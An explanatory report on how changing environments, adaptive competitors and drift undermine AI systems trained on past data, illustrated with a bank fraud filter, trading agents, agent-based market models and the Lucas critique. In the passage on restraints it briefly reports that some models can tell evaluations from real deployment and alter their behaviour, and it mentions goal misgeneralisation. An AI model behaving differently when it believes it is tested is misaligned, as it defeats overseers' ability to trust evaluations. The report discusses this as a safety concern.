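# Changing environments, adaptive competitors and the safety of AI systems trained on past data

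## What it means for an environment to change and for a system to stay safe

Engineers build a machine-learning system by fitting a model to records of the past, rather than writing its rules by hand, and then use it in new situations. This works well as long as the new situations resemble the records. But prices, customers, technology and laws all change, and the system itself may cause some of the change once other people notice how it behaves and find a way to profit from it. Since the 1990s, economists have used agent-based models to study markets in which traders adapt to one another. These models simulate many agents, each with its own rule, whose interactions produce the overall outcomes. For AI safety, the practical problem is deciding whether to deploy a learned system, or keep one running, when the world may be growing less like the data it was trained on.

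A fund might train a model on last year's prices and headlines, then let it decide each week which shares to buy and sell. Thousands of agents built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) already trade with their users' money, according to *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026).

Consider a bank that runs a fraud filter. Its engineers trained the filter on last year's card payments, each labeled honest or fraudulent. The filter gives every new payment a risk score, and the bank then lets the payment through, blocks it or passes it to an investigator.

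### What can shift

The data-generating process is whatever produces the observations a system learns from and those it later receives. For the fund, that means companies, central banks, journalists and every other trader. For the bank, it means shoppers, shops, criminals and the bank's own rules about which payments go through.

A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time, and non-stationary if they do. The outcomes of a stationary process can still vary widely. Rolls of a fair die are stationary although the results differ, and a stock market could be stationary and still crash about once a decade. A system fitted to one quiet year of that market would eventually encounter its first crash even though the process had not changed.

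*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of drift. In this definition, x is the inputs (the amount, country and hour of a payment), y is the outcome (fraud or not), and Pₜ(x, y) is the probability of each combination at time t. The data drift if Pₜ(x, y) changes between time t and some later time. Traditional supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known outcomes, assumes that training data and deployment data share one distribution, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

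The prediction is only part of the system. The system also has a policy, the rule it uses to turn what it observes into actions, and any harm to people comes from those actions. A bank could block every payment that its fraud model scores above 0.9, or it could send every payment that scores above 0.2 to an investigator. Both policies would use the same model, but they would inconvenience different customers.

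The probability P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each outcome is given the input. When only P(x) changes, researchers call it covariate shift. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector that was trained on data from sunny days and is then used in rain and snow, although what counts as a car has not changed. When P(y | x) changes, researchers usually call it concept drift, or real concept drift. For example, the same dose of a drug has a different effect on a patient who has developed resistance to it.

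An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a month, and its fraud filter learned last year that foreign payments are the risky ones. Suppose also that investigators check up to 20,000 foreign payments and catch every fraud among those they check.

| | Domestic payments (fraud rate) | Foreign payments (fraud rate) | All frauds | Frauds caught | Frauds missed |
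|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80,000 (0.5%) | 20,000 (3%) | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Inputs change | 50,000 (0.5%) | 50,000 (3%) | 1,750 | 600 | 1,150 |
| Relation changes | 80,000 (1%) | 20,000 (1%) | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

In the middle row, everything the filter learned is still true. Foreign payments still carry a 3% risk of fraud, but there are more of them than the investigators can check, so missed frauds nearly triple. The bank can anticipate this just by counting payments. In the bottom row, the mix of payments and the total number of frauds are the same as last year, but missed frauds have doubled because the filter is sending investigators to the wrong payments. The bank will find out only when customers report the frauds.

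Real payment data can come close to the middle row. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) fitted models to the earliest 60% of a public set of online transactions and tested them on four later windows. Depending on the window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features had shifted by a statistically significant amount. Ozechi found no detectable change in the relation between inputs and fraud, and a classifier trained on fraud labels did not get significantly worse. But an anomaly detector, which flags unusual payments without using labels, did get worse. Its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught) fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Stale training data seems to explain only a small part of this fall, because detectors fitted to the newer windows scored only 6 to 10% higher and declined in a similar way. The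 number of shifted features is therefore a poor measure of danger, since the same shift can leave one model's performance intact and coincide with a clear decline in another's.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, deliberately altered the same dataset. Monitors that work without outcome labels caught the artificial input changes in every monitoring window, but missed a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes that left the inputs the same. The perfect detection rate may be partly because the artificial changes were easy to spot. The miss, however, would happen with any data, because a monitor that uses only inputs can't detect a change that doesn't affect them. Outcome labels arrive days or weeks late in card fraud and can take years in medicine.

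The split between a change in inputs and a change in the relation is less clean than in the table, partly because it depends on which inputs the data include. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients. If patients in general become sicker, the recorded link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works exactly as before. This would be a change in inputs if the data included severity, but without severity it shows up as a change in the relation.

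The other complication is inputs that never occurred before. Suppose a new kind of digital wallet appears and criminals start using it. Last year's records contain no such payments, so it makes no sense to ask whether the relation between wallet payments and fraud has changed. Chen and Xia show that the standard definition of concept shift fails in such cases, as do the error bounds that rely on it. They instead match new cases mainly to nearby old ones and measure how far the outcomes differ within each pair. This gives a well-defined number, but the bank must still judge whether last year's nearest payment is any guide to a wallet payment.

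### Where the change comes from

Outside drift is change that would have happened without the system, such as a rise in interest rates or the Christmas rush. A reactive environment changes in response to the deployed system, as when a fund's large order pushes up the price it pays. Researchers model this formally by treating the later data as a function of the deployed model. An adaptive competitor is an agent that changes its behaviour to gain from the system's behaviour, such as a rival who buys just ahead of the fund's predictable Monday orders or a criminal who tries small payments until one gets through.

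An adaptive competitor makes an environment reactive, but an environment can also react without one. The fund's own orders can move the price even if nobody is trying to exploit it. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a fraud-detection system in commercial use, separates the sources of change because the system handles them with different mechanisms. One mechanism deals with fraudsters who are carefully trying to avoid detection, and another deals with ordinary business changes, such as a decision to run more or fewer investigations next month.

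The kind of shift is not enough to identify its source. In the bottom row of the table, fraud moved from foreign to domestic payments, and two different causes could produce the same monthly figures. Foreign banks may have introduced better cards, which would be outside drift, and refitting the filter on newer data would probably fix the problem. Or criminals may have worked out that this bank checks foreign payments. In that case, refitting would direct the filter's checks at domestic payments, and the criminals could move again.

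Papers on drift use the terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" in different ways. "Exogenous" often describes drift that comes from outside the system, and "endogenous" often describes a reaction to the system. But Barboza and colleagues use "endogenous drift" for any change in how one variable affects another, regardless of the cause.

### What "safe" means

In this report, a system is safe if harm stays within a stated limit, with a stated probability, over a stated period, and if the system keeps to its intended aims and restraints.

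The harm condition fits in one line. With H for the total harm over a period T, L for the limit and p for the accepted risk, it requires

P(H > L during T) ≤ p.

The fund might accept a 1% risk of losing more than 10% of its money in a quarter. The bank needs at least two limits, because its filter can both miss fraud and block honest customers. It might accept up to £2 million of missed fraud a quarter, and a blocked card for no more than one honest customer in 500. The period matters because a 1% risk per quarter, if the quarters are independent, adds up to an 18% chance of at least one breach in five years.

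The people responsible for the system have to choose L, T and p. Whether the system meets them depends on the data-generating process over the coming quarter, but the evidence comes from earlier quarters. If the process shifts, a risk that really was 1% can become 20% even if nobody changes the system. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make a similar point about AI systems in general in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that someone has to justify applying test results to the setting where a system is used, and that a high score is not a justification. They add that this is especially hard to justify for a chatbot, because a user's next message can depend on the model's last answer.

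The condition on aims and restraints is needed because a system can stay within its harm limit by unacceptable means. For example, a trading system could keep its losses under 10% by spreading false rumours about companies or trading shares the fund has ruled out. It might also keep its skills in new conditions but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

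Some restraints hold up in tests. When Wang added a single rule to the prompt, asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, one agent's share in stocks dropped by 30.3 percentage points across six paired runs, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. This is decent evidence that the model follows such a rule on recorded markets, where no one could respond to its trades, but weaker evidence that it would do so in live ones. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, so good behaviour in tests needs to be verified separately.

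### Why performance is a poor stand-in for safety

Accuracy gives every error equal weight, although errors differ in cost. If the filter misjudges 1,000 more £3 coffee purchases out of 100,000 payments, its accuracy drops by one percentage point and the bank loses at most £3,000. If it instead misses one more business transfer, worth £250,000, its accuracy drops by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

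British fraud figures also show the number of cases and their total cost moving in opposite directions, though they describe the whole country and not any one filter. According to UK Finance (2026), the trade body for the country's banks, cases of remote banking fraud rose by 11% in 2025 while losses from them fell by 27%, because the average case cost about a third less. In a comparable example from medicine, Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 emergency-department visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% left out something clinically relevant, yet assessors rated the average potential harm as low. That average is only partly reassuring, because a summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy" may have no effect for years and then keep a patient from the right drug.

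Harm can also rise while average performance holds up or improves. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, returned 12.1% between January and early November 2026 in Wang's data, and 17.2% over 2020. But in 2020 it also fell 33.7% from its peak, compared with 8.9% in 2026. A fund with a 10% loss limit would have breached it in the 2020 crash, and a client who had to sell in March would not have benefited from the good return for the year.

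A good return may be weak evidence of a good policy. In the median of Wang's 91 test runs, 78% of the return came from exposure to the market and to broad investment styles, such as growth stocks. When an agent's return depends mostly on market conditions, its record gives little information about how it would perform under different ones.

The British figures for the first half of 2026 give an even stronger reason not to judge a fraud filter by its case count. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal pays without the account holder's permission, fell by 17% to 1.64 million incidents. Authorised fraud, in which the criminal talks the account holder into paying, rose by 25% to 138,345 cases, a rise that a team monitoring only unauthorised payments would have missed. Total cases fell by roughly 15%, but losses rose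 by 8%, because an authorised case cost about £2,280 on average and an unauthorised one about £210.

Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, thinks criminals changed tactics because the filters got better. In UK Finance's release on the 2025 figures, he says they "have adapted, shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people". The national totals fit his account, but they would also fit a boom in online marketplaces that had nothing to do with the banks' defences, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

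### The judgement and its steps

Whoever is responsible for an AI system trained on past data has to choose whether to run it as it is, restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. The choice starts from the system's stated aims, restraints and limits on harm, because without them no result counts as a failure. It also helps to know how adaptation can affect a market, and the best-studied examples are simulated markets.

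The next step is to identify the cause of the change, because it determines how far the other evidence can be trusted. If the environment is changing for reasons unrelated to the system, old records may still be a fair test. If it is reacting to the system, old records cannot contain that reaction, so the next step is to work out how much they can show. Tests must then cover what the data cannot, first among other agents that adapt for their own reasons and then against an opponent trained to beat the system. Neither kind of test establishes whether the system keeps to its aims and restraints in new conditions, so that needs a separate check. It makes sense to decide on retraining only after these steps, and retraining may repair the system or may start another round of adaptation. The version that is then put into use needs monitoring, along with limits that reduce the damage if the judgement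 was wrong.

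## What agent-based models of markets found

In most uses of machine learning, the learner's own activity does not affect the data it learns from. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* points out that simulated markets are different, because every trader who learns also changes the prices that the other traders are learning from. The economists who built these markets therefore could not treat the process that generated the data as fixed.

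### A forecast that defeats itself

In the simplest example, from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They cannot consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

Suppose all 100 people used the same forecasting method. If it predicted 40 visitors, everyone would go, and if it predicted 80, nobody would. Both forecasts would be wrong because everyone had believed them.

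Arthur therefore gave each simulated person their own set of methods for predicting attendance, such as assuming it would be the same as last week or the same as five weeks ago. Each person followed whichever of their methods was currently the most accurate, then updated the accuracy scores of all their methods once the week's attendance was known. Average attendance always settled at 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who expected a crowd every third week stayed at home that week. At any time, about 40% of the methods in use predicted more than 60 visitors and about 60% predicted fewer, but the methods that made up those shares kept changing throughout the simulation.

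Nothing outside the group changes in this model. The bar, the threshold and people's tastes stay the same, and nothing is random after Arthur has handed out the methods. Someone who recorded only the average attendance would conclude that the process was stationary, but anyone who relied on the method that did best in last year's records would probably find that it stopped working.

If each person predicts a crowd with probability 0.4, nobody can do better by predicting differently. This Nash equilibrium explains the steady average, but it does not help anyone choose which method to use next Thursday. Zambrano (2004) worked out the equilibria of the bar problem and analysed mathematically where the agents' way of learning leads.

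### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, built a market on the same idea. Its 25 traders divide their money between a bond, which pays fixed interest, and a stock, which pays a varying dividend. The dividend d follows

dₜ = d̄ + 0.95(dₜ₋₁ − d̄) + εₜ,

where d̄ is its long-run average and ε is a random shock with a constant variance. The dividend process is stationary and there is no outside drift, so any lasting change in how the market behaves has to come from the traders.

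Each period begins with a new dividend and a description of the market in 12 yes-or-no facts. Six of the facts, which the authors call fundamental, compare the price with the dividend. Four are technical, meaning they concern only past prices, and record whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods. The last two carry no information, because one is always "yes" and the other is always "no". The authors included them to measure how often traders act on useless facts.

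Every trader has 100 rules, each made up of a condition and a forecast. The condition requires some of the facts about the market to be true or false and ignores the rest. For example, a rule might apply when the price has risen for three periods and is still below a certain multiple of the dividend, and forecast that next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's. A trader finds which of their rules match the current market and combines the forecasts of the most accurate ones.

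The forecast determines how many shares the trader wants:

x = (F − p(1 + r)) / (λσ²).

Here F is the forecast of next period's price plus dividend, p is today's price, r is the interest rate, λ is the trader's risk aversion and σ² is the uncertainty of the forecast. A trader wants more shares if the stock is expected to return more than the bond, and fewer if the forecast has been unreliable.

The market then needs a price at which the traders together want exactly the 25 shares that exist. If all of them were equally uncertain, that price would be

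p = (average F − λσ²) / (1 + r).

The feedback arises because the price the traders are trying to forecast depends mainly on their average forecast.

In the next period the traders compare the forecasts with what happened and update each rule's accuracy score, a running average of its squared errors. Occasionally a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, replaces each trader's worst rules. It makes new rules by mutation, which randomly changes parts of a good rule, or by crossover, which combines parts of two good rules. The traders therefore change which rules they trust from one period to the next, but get new rules less often.

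Arthur and colleagues compared a slow-learning market, in which the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, with a "medium" speed one, in which it ran every 250. They ran each version 25 times, for 250,000 periods each time. They also changed two other settings, but later found that changing only the learning interval produced materially the same results.

In the slow market, the price converged on the rational-expectations equilibrium, where traders' forecasts are right on average and no one has reason to change them. Most traders were already forecasting something close to the equilibrium, so anyone who forecast something else kept being wrong. Technical conditions were useless and gradually disappeared from traders' rules.

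In the faster market, technical conditions spread and stayed, even in informal runs of a million periods. Trading volume was about three times as high, extreme price changes were more common, and there were temporary bubbles and crashes. The authors think this happened because unusual beliefs can support one another. If enough traders have rules that forecast another rise after the price has risen, they buy, the price goes up and the rules score well. A shared forecast can therefore be partly self-fulfilling in this market, unlike at El Farol, where it is always self-defeating.

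One small experiment is directly relevant to a model that nobody retrains. In some early runs, Arthur and colleagues froze the rules of successful traders and put those traders back into the market much later. The traders did worse than average, although the dividend process had not changed. Arthur and colleagues call these experiments exploratory and give no figures, so the result does not show how quickly a frozen strategy loses its value. It does show that a strategy can lose value purely because other traders have kept learning.

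### The biased mutation operator

Much of the technical trading in the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market came from a flaw in the program. Ehrentreich rebuilt the market and found that the mutation step tended to add conditions to rules whether or not those conditions were useful (*The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, 2002).

Each of the 12 facts is either "set" in a rule, meaning that the rule requires a yes or a no, or ignored. When the original program mutated a set fact, it left it set with probability 1/3 and made it ignored with probability 2/3. When it mutated an ignored fact, it made it set with probability 2/3. If P is the share of facts that are set before mutation, the share among the mutated facts afterwards is

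P′ = P/3 + 2(1 − P)/3 = (2 − P)/3.

Mutation leaves P, the share of set facts, unchanged only when P is one half. Rules in the market normally had a much smaller share, because other parts of the program penalised complicated rules, so mutation kept adding set facts. For example, if the program mutated 100 set facts and 900 ignored ones, about 633 of the 1,000 would end up set. The genetic algorithm ran four times as often in the faster market, so the bias was stronger there and made it look as if the traders had discovered technical analysis.

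Ehrentreich made the mutation step neutral and added a check that removed contradictory conditions. The traders then stopped using all their conditions, both fundamental and technical, at every learning speed. This result was so consistent that Ehrentreich tested whether they could still learn at all, by giving them a dividend that alternated in a regular pattern. They started using conditions again and earned more than traders who had none.

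The price series still depended on the speed of learning. Ehrentreich compared the corrected market with published figures for the original. Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme price changes are, and is zero for a normal distribution.

| Average periods between runs of the genetic algorithm | Excess kurtosis, original | Excess kurtosis, corrected | Trading volume, original | Trading volume, corrected |
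|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.355 | 0.244 |
| 250 | 0.320 | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.271 |
| 20 | – | 0.050 | – | 0.876 |
| 1 | – | 9.046 | – | 1.359 |

When traders get new rules every 250 periods, the corrected market is still close to equilibrium, whereas the original was already turbulent. Trading volume is clearly higher once the interval is down to 20 periods, but extreme price changes become common only when traders get new rules every period. The corrected market still has two regimes, but the turbulent one needs much faster learning than the original paper reported, and it arises without lasting technical trading.

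The flaw also undermined later work on the same market. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, Joshi, Parker and Bedau simulated four situations 45 times each and found that a trader earned more by using technical rules whatever the others did, although everyone would have been richer if nobody had used them. In the corrected market, technical traders did slightly better only at the start, before prices had settled.

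The correction is also open to question. In a 2009 review of Ehrentreich's later book, LeBaron, who helped to build the Santa Fe market, accepts that the choice of mutation step changes the result dramatically. But the book also suggests that the traders may have lost their technical rules largely through random drift, because noisy market data make it hard to tell which rules are better. In one of its experiments, the technical rules seemed to forecast more accurately than the alternatives. The corrected mutation step is also biased, as Ehrentreich acknowledged in 2002, because mutation can never restore technical conditions once a trader has none left. It is therefore still unclear whether traders like these would reject technical trading on its merits. Anyone who tests a system against simulated traders has good reason to try several learning procedures, because changing one minor procedure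 reversed a main result here.

### Market ecology

The traders in both of Arthur's models learn, but a market can change even if none of its traders learn. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, first drafted in 1994, treats trading strategies like biological species, where a strategy's population is the amount of money invested in it. Profitable strategies accumulate money and unprofitable ones lose it. The equations for these flows are the same as those in a standard model of animal populations.

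Money matters because trading moves prices. In Farmer's model, a net order of size ω changes the price according to

log Pₜ₊₁ − log Pₜ = ω/λ,

where λ now stands for liquidity, the amount of trading the market can absorb. If a fund has found a pattern that promises a 1% gain, an order equal to 1% of λ will push the price up by about 1% and use up the whole gain. A strategy that worked well with £1 million may therefore earn nothing with £100 million. Traders call this crowding.

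Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors estimate what a stock is worth from its dividends and buy when the price is lower than that. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders act mostly at random, with a slight tendency to buy when the stock is cheap. The value investors estimate dividend growth from past data, but none of the three groups ever changes its trading rule. Only their wealth changes:

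Wᵢ(t + 1) = (1 + f πᵢ(t)) Wᵢ(t),

where Wᵢ is the wealth in strategy i, πᵢ is its return and f is how strongly investors' money follows performance. With f = 1, investors simply leave their gains and losses where they are.

The return on each strategy depends on how much wealth is invested in each of the three. When Scholl and colleagues kept the noise traders at 42% of total wealth, the average returns of value investing and trend following each fell steadily as more money went into that strategy. All three strategies return 2.05% a year when noise traders hold about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. An investor could not distinguish this from the 2% return for buying and holding the stock, so the market is then close to what economists call efficient, meaning that no strategy reliably beats the rest.

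On average, wealth moves towards that point from most starting positions, but individual simulations wander widely and were often more than 20% away from it after 200 simulated years. This happens because returns vary so much that it takes a very long record to confirm that one strategy is better than another, and in the meantime money flows to strategies that were merely lucky. Scholl and colleagues tested this explanation by varying f between 0.1 and 3, which made little difference to the speed of convergence, while changing how erratically the noise traders behaved made a substantial difference.

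These wanderings affect risk far more than they affect average returns. In one 200-year run, the wealth of the three groups statistically accounted for 79% of the variation in the stock's volatility and 33% of the variation in the gap between its price and its underlying value. Volatility was highest when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. A fund that knew how much money each kind of trader had could have anticipated some of this risk. Doing so in real markets would require records of who traded with whom. Most researchers cannot get these records, but regulators potentially can.

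The relations between strategies can change too. Near the equilibrium, each of the three earns more when either of the others gets more money. But once value investors hold 55% of the wealth, more money in trend following lowers value investors' returns, while more money in value investing still raises trend followers' returns. Ecologists would call the trend followers predators and the value investors prey, though both groups still follow the same rules as before. In the same way, a rival could start to profit at a fund's expense without changing what it does, and so without being an adaptive competitor in the sense defined earlier.

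*The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) is the best-known general statement of the evolutionary view. Lo proposed the hypothesis to reconcile the theory that prices rationally reflect all information with evidence that fear and greed drive markets. It holds that traders compete, adapt by trial and error and drop out if they fail, so a market's efficiency depends on who is trading in it and how well they have adapted to current conditions. A strategy may work for years, fail when conditions or competitors change, and later work again. The hypothesis fits both the Santa Fe market and the ecological models, but it does not specify how fast these changes happen, so a risk manager could not use it alone to estimate when a particular strategy will fail.

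### Learning, reallocation and entry

"Adaptation" therefore covers three mechanisms: traders learn, capital moves between strategies, and new strategies appear. LeBaron (2010), in *Active and Passive Learning in Agent-based Financial Markets*, calls the first active learning, in which agents switch strategy, and the second passive learning, in which wealth builds up in strategies that have done relatively well. LeBaron notes that most simulated markets contain some of both and that the two may behave quite differently. The models above are useful partly because they separate them.

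| Model | Do agents learn? | Does the division of wealth affect the outcome? | Can new strategies appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Farol | Yes, by switching methods | No, there is no wealth | No |
| Santa Fe market | Yes | No | Yes, within a fixed set of conditions |
| Scholl and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

In the Santa Fe market, the formula for x does not include a trader's wealth, so a trader who has lost nearly everything moves the price as much as one who has become rich.

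The mechanisms leave different evidence, as the bank's fraud filter illustrates. Criminals learn when they find that the filter overlooks small payments and start making them. Capital moves, in effect, when gangs that always made small payments prosper and expand while the others give up. The bank would see more small frauds in both cases, but in the second no criminal has changed method, so last year's records should already contain some examples. A new strategy, such as fraud through the new digital wallet imagined earlier, would be missing from the records.

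LeBaron (2010), in *Wealth Dynamics and a Bias Toward Momentum Trading*, finds that wealth converges on the best forecasting settings in a simple market where all investors have logarithmic utility, a particular attitude to risk. But LeBaron considers this kind of selection "far from generic", whereas an old argument for efficient markets assumes that capital reliably moves to the best forecasters. A rival's growing wealth is therefore only weak evidence that its model of the market is right.

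Economists know least about the entry of new strategies. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) produces realistic price movements with learning agents that have different preferences, but it lists the lack of selection and replacement as a limitation. Some newer simulations, such as *FinEvo* (2026), include both. Scholl and colleagues leave open whether a steady supply of new strategies would make markets more or less stable.

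### What toy models can establish

A toy model can show that something is possible and which assumptions are enough to produce it. The Santa Fe market shows that a strategy can become outdated even when nothing outside the market changes. In the model of Scholl and colleagues, a market can become dangerous without anyone learning. Both results matter to anyone who assumes that a stable economy means a stable data-generating process.

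Neither model can show how often such things happen in real markets or how long they take. A period in the Santa Fe market does not correspond to any real unit of time, so "every 250 periods" cannot be converted into a retraining schedule. Scholl and colleagues took some settings from market data, but chose their parameters partly to make the model interesting, for instance so that each strategy would be profitable under some conditions.

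Realistic output is also limited evidence that a model has the right mechanism. Real markets alternate between turbulent and calm periods. The original Santa Fe market reproduced this pattern with learning traders, and Scholl and colleagues reproduced it with fixed rules and moving wealth, so the pattern alone cannot show which mechanism is at work. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) still lists understanding this volatility among the field's substantial accomplishments, along with work on how trades move prices and how risk spreads through the financial system. That seems fair if "understanding" means having plausible explanations, rather than being able to identify the cause from prices alone.

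Economists who prefer rational-expectations models object more broadly that the builder of an agent-based model has a great deal of freedom, because there is roughly one way to be perfectly rational and an unlimited number of ways to fall short of it. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*, borrow a phrase from the economist Christopher Sims and warn of getting lost in the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Equilibrium models avoid this problem by assuming that people in aggregate behave as if they were rational, even if no individual is. The Santa Fe market supports the objection, since its most striking result depended on an arbitrary detail of how the traders got new ideas. The economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent had predicted that its traders would find the rational equilibrium, and Ehrentreich concludes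 that the corrected market partly supports their prediction.

However, equilibrium economists do not assume that patterns in past data will last. Farmer and Geanakoplos give the example of the link between inflation and economic output. Governments might hope to raise output by printing money, but workers eventually notice that prices are rising along with their wages, and the extra output disappears. High inflation and falling output in the 1970s supported this argument. The general point, known as the Lucas critique, is that a statistical relation can break down when someone starts to rely on it. Relying on a relation can also make it more accurate. When traders adopted the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, actual prices moved closer to the formula.

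The two camps agree that people adapt to policies and models, and disagree mainly about where the adaptation leads and how soon. Farmer and Geanakoplos think this should be settled case by case, using evidence. They point out that a market may never reach an equilibrium that has been proved to exist, because the usual process of adjusting prices to supply and demand can cycle without settling. Even if a market does reach equilibrium, the time it takes matters for judging safety. Farmer roughly estimates that markets take years to decades to become efficient. A fund with a quarterly loss limit could therefore breach it many times before the market reached equilibrium, even if the equilibrium theory was eventually proved right.

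## Finding out why the environment is changing

In the simulated markets, strategies lost value because other traders learned or because money moved, and nothing outside the market had to change. The manager of a real fund sees only that returns have fallen, not why. Depending on the cause, retraining the model might restore returns or give rivals a new pattern to exploit.

### Four cases

The table lists four possible situations, with examples for the bank's fraud filter. The row for reactive environments excludes adaptive competitors, which have their own row.

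| Case | Example | What past data still show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed process | Fraud follows the same pattern every year | The range of outcomes to expect, if the records are long enough to include rare ones | Keep the model and collect more data on rare losses |
| Outside drift | Foreign banks issue safer cards | How the filter would have done under earlier conditions, with recent records the best guide | Retrain on recent data |
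| Reactive environment | Honest customers leave after the bank blocks their cards | What happens under the policies the bank has already used | Measure the reaction and choose a policy that allows for it |
| Adaptive competitor | Criminals find out which payments the bank does not check | Which tactics criminals have used so far, but not which they will use next | Test against opponents who search for weaknesses, and limit what they can gain |

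One system can face several of these at once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives examples from hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever model the hospital uses, which is outside drift. A model that sorts patients by urgency may affect when people arrive. A patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra follow-up care might exaggerate their symptoms. That patient is an adaptive competitor in the sense used here, although they mean the hospital no harm.

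### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in the 1970s, when governments used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, b, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is a random shock and b is a set of numbers describing how people behave, such as how much of an extra pound they spend. Economists estimated b from past data. To compare two policies, they changed x and left b alone.

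Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that b results from people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If λ is the government's policy, then b is a function of λ, written b(λ), and an estimate of b made under one policy may not hold under another.

A tax credit for firms that buy equipment shows how much this can matter. Earlier economists had estimated its effect on investment by assuming that firms expected the credit to last for ever. In Lucas's model, the effect is proportional to

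1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

Here r is the annual cost of capital (0.14), δ is the rate at which equipment wears out (0.15), q is the chance that a credit now absent will be in force next year, and p is the chance that a credit now in force will still be in force next year. For a permanent credit, q is close to 0 and p is close to 1, so the expression is 0.29. If the credit is usually absent for five years and then available for one, q is 0.2 and p is 0, so the expression is 1.31. The same credit has about 4.5 times the effect when it is temporary, because firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas thought a more realistic account of investment delays would reduce the ratio somewhat.

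The bank has the same difficulty if it tries out stricter checks for a week. Criminals can wait until the week is over, so the bank doesn't learn how they would respond to a permanent change.

Lucas also argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. Forecasters in the 1970s refitted their equations often, adjusted them after each run of errors and mostly ignored data from before 1947. These habits made sense only if b was drifting. A model that its users keep adjusting can predict the next quarter well and still be useless for predicting the effect of a new policy. Similarly, if a filter does well because the bank updates it every month, the bank can't infer from that performance how criminals would respond to different rules.

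Lucas accepted that some drift, such as technological change, has nothing to do with adaptation. He also expected that when a government follows a stable rule that people understand, their responses will be regular enough to predict from past data. He advised policymakers to be open about their rules. This advice is awkward for the bank, because publishing a rule would make criminals' responses easier to predict but would also help them avoid the checks.

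### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have worked out a version of the problem for a single classifier and the people it judges, which they call strategic classification. In the basic model, which Podimata (2025) reviews in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, an organisation announces a rule f. A person with true features x then chooses which features x̂ to present, so as to maximise

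value(x̂; f) − cost(x, x̂).

Suppose the bank checks every payment above £500. Avoiding a check is worth £200 to a criminal, and every pound they cut from a payment costs them a pound. A criminal who wanted £650 will take £500 instead, while one who wanted £800 will still take £800. If the bank wants to check everyone who originally wanted more than £500, it should therefore lower the limit to £300. Criminals who wanted between £300 and £500 will then cut their payments to £300, but those who wanted more will not, because the cut would cost them more than £200. But the bank will also check honest customers who spend between £300 and £500.

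The solution depends on knowing that avoiding a check is worth £200 to criminals. If it were really worth £400, criminals who wanted as much as £700 would get past the new limit. Most work in the field assumes that the organisation knows what people gain and what it costs them to change. It also usually assumes that people know the rule exactly, which Podimata describes as far from the truth.

Some changes in behaviour are welcome. A student who studies harder to pass an admissions test may become a better student, whereas opening several credit accounts to raise a credit score does not make a borrower more reliable. Podimata distinguishes features that affect the true outcome from those that are only correlated with it. The bank might find that shops have started checking customers' identities more carefully to stop the filter from blocking their sales. That reaction would not be a reason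 to switch the filter off.

### The distribution map

Strategic classification requires a theory of why people react. Performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes only the result. If θ stands for the deployed model, the distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying it. The map is ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

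for any two models θ and θ′, where W measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. With ε = 0 the data do not react at all. A small ε means that a small change to the model can cause only a small change in the data.

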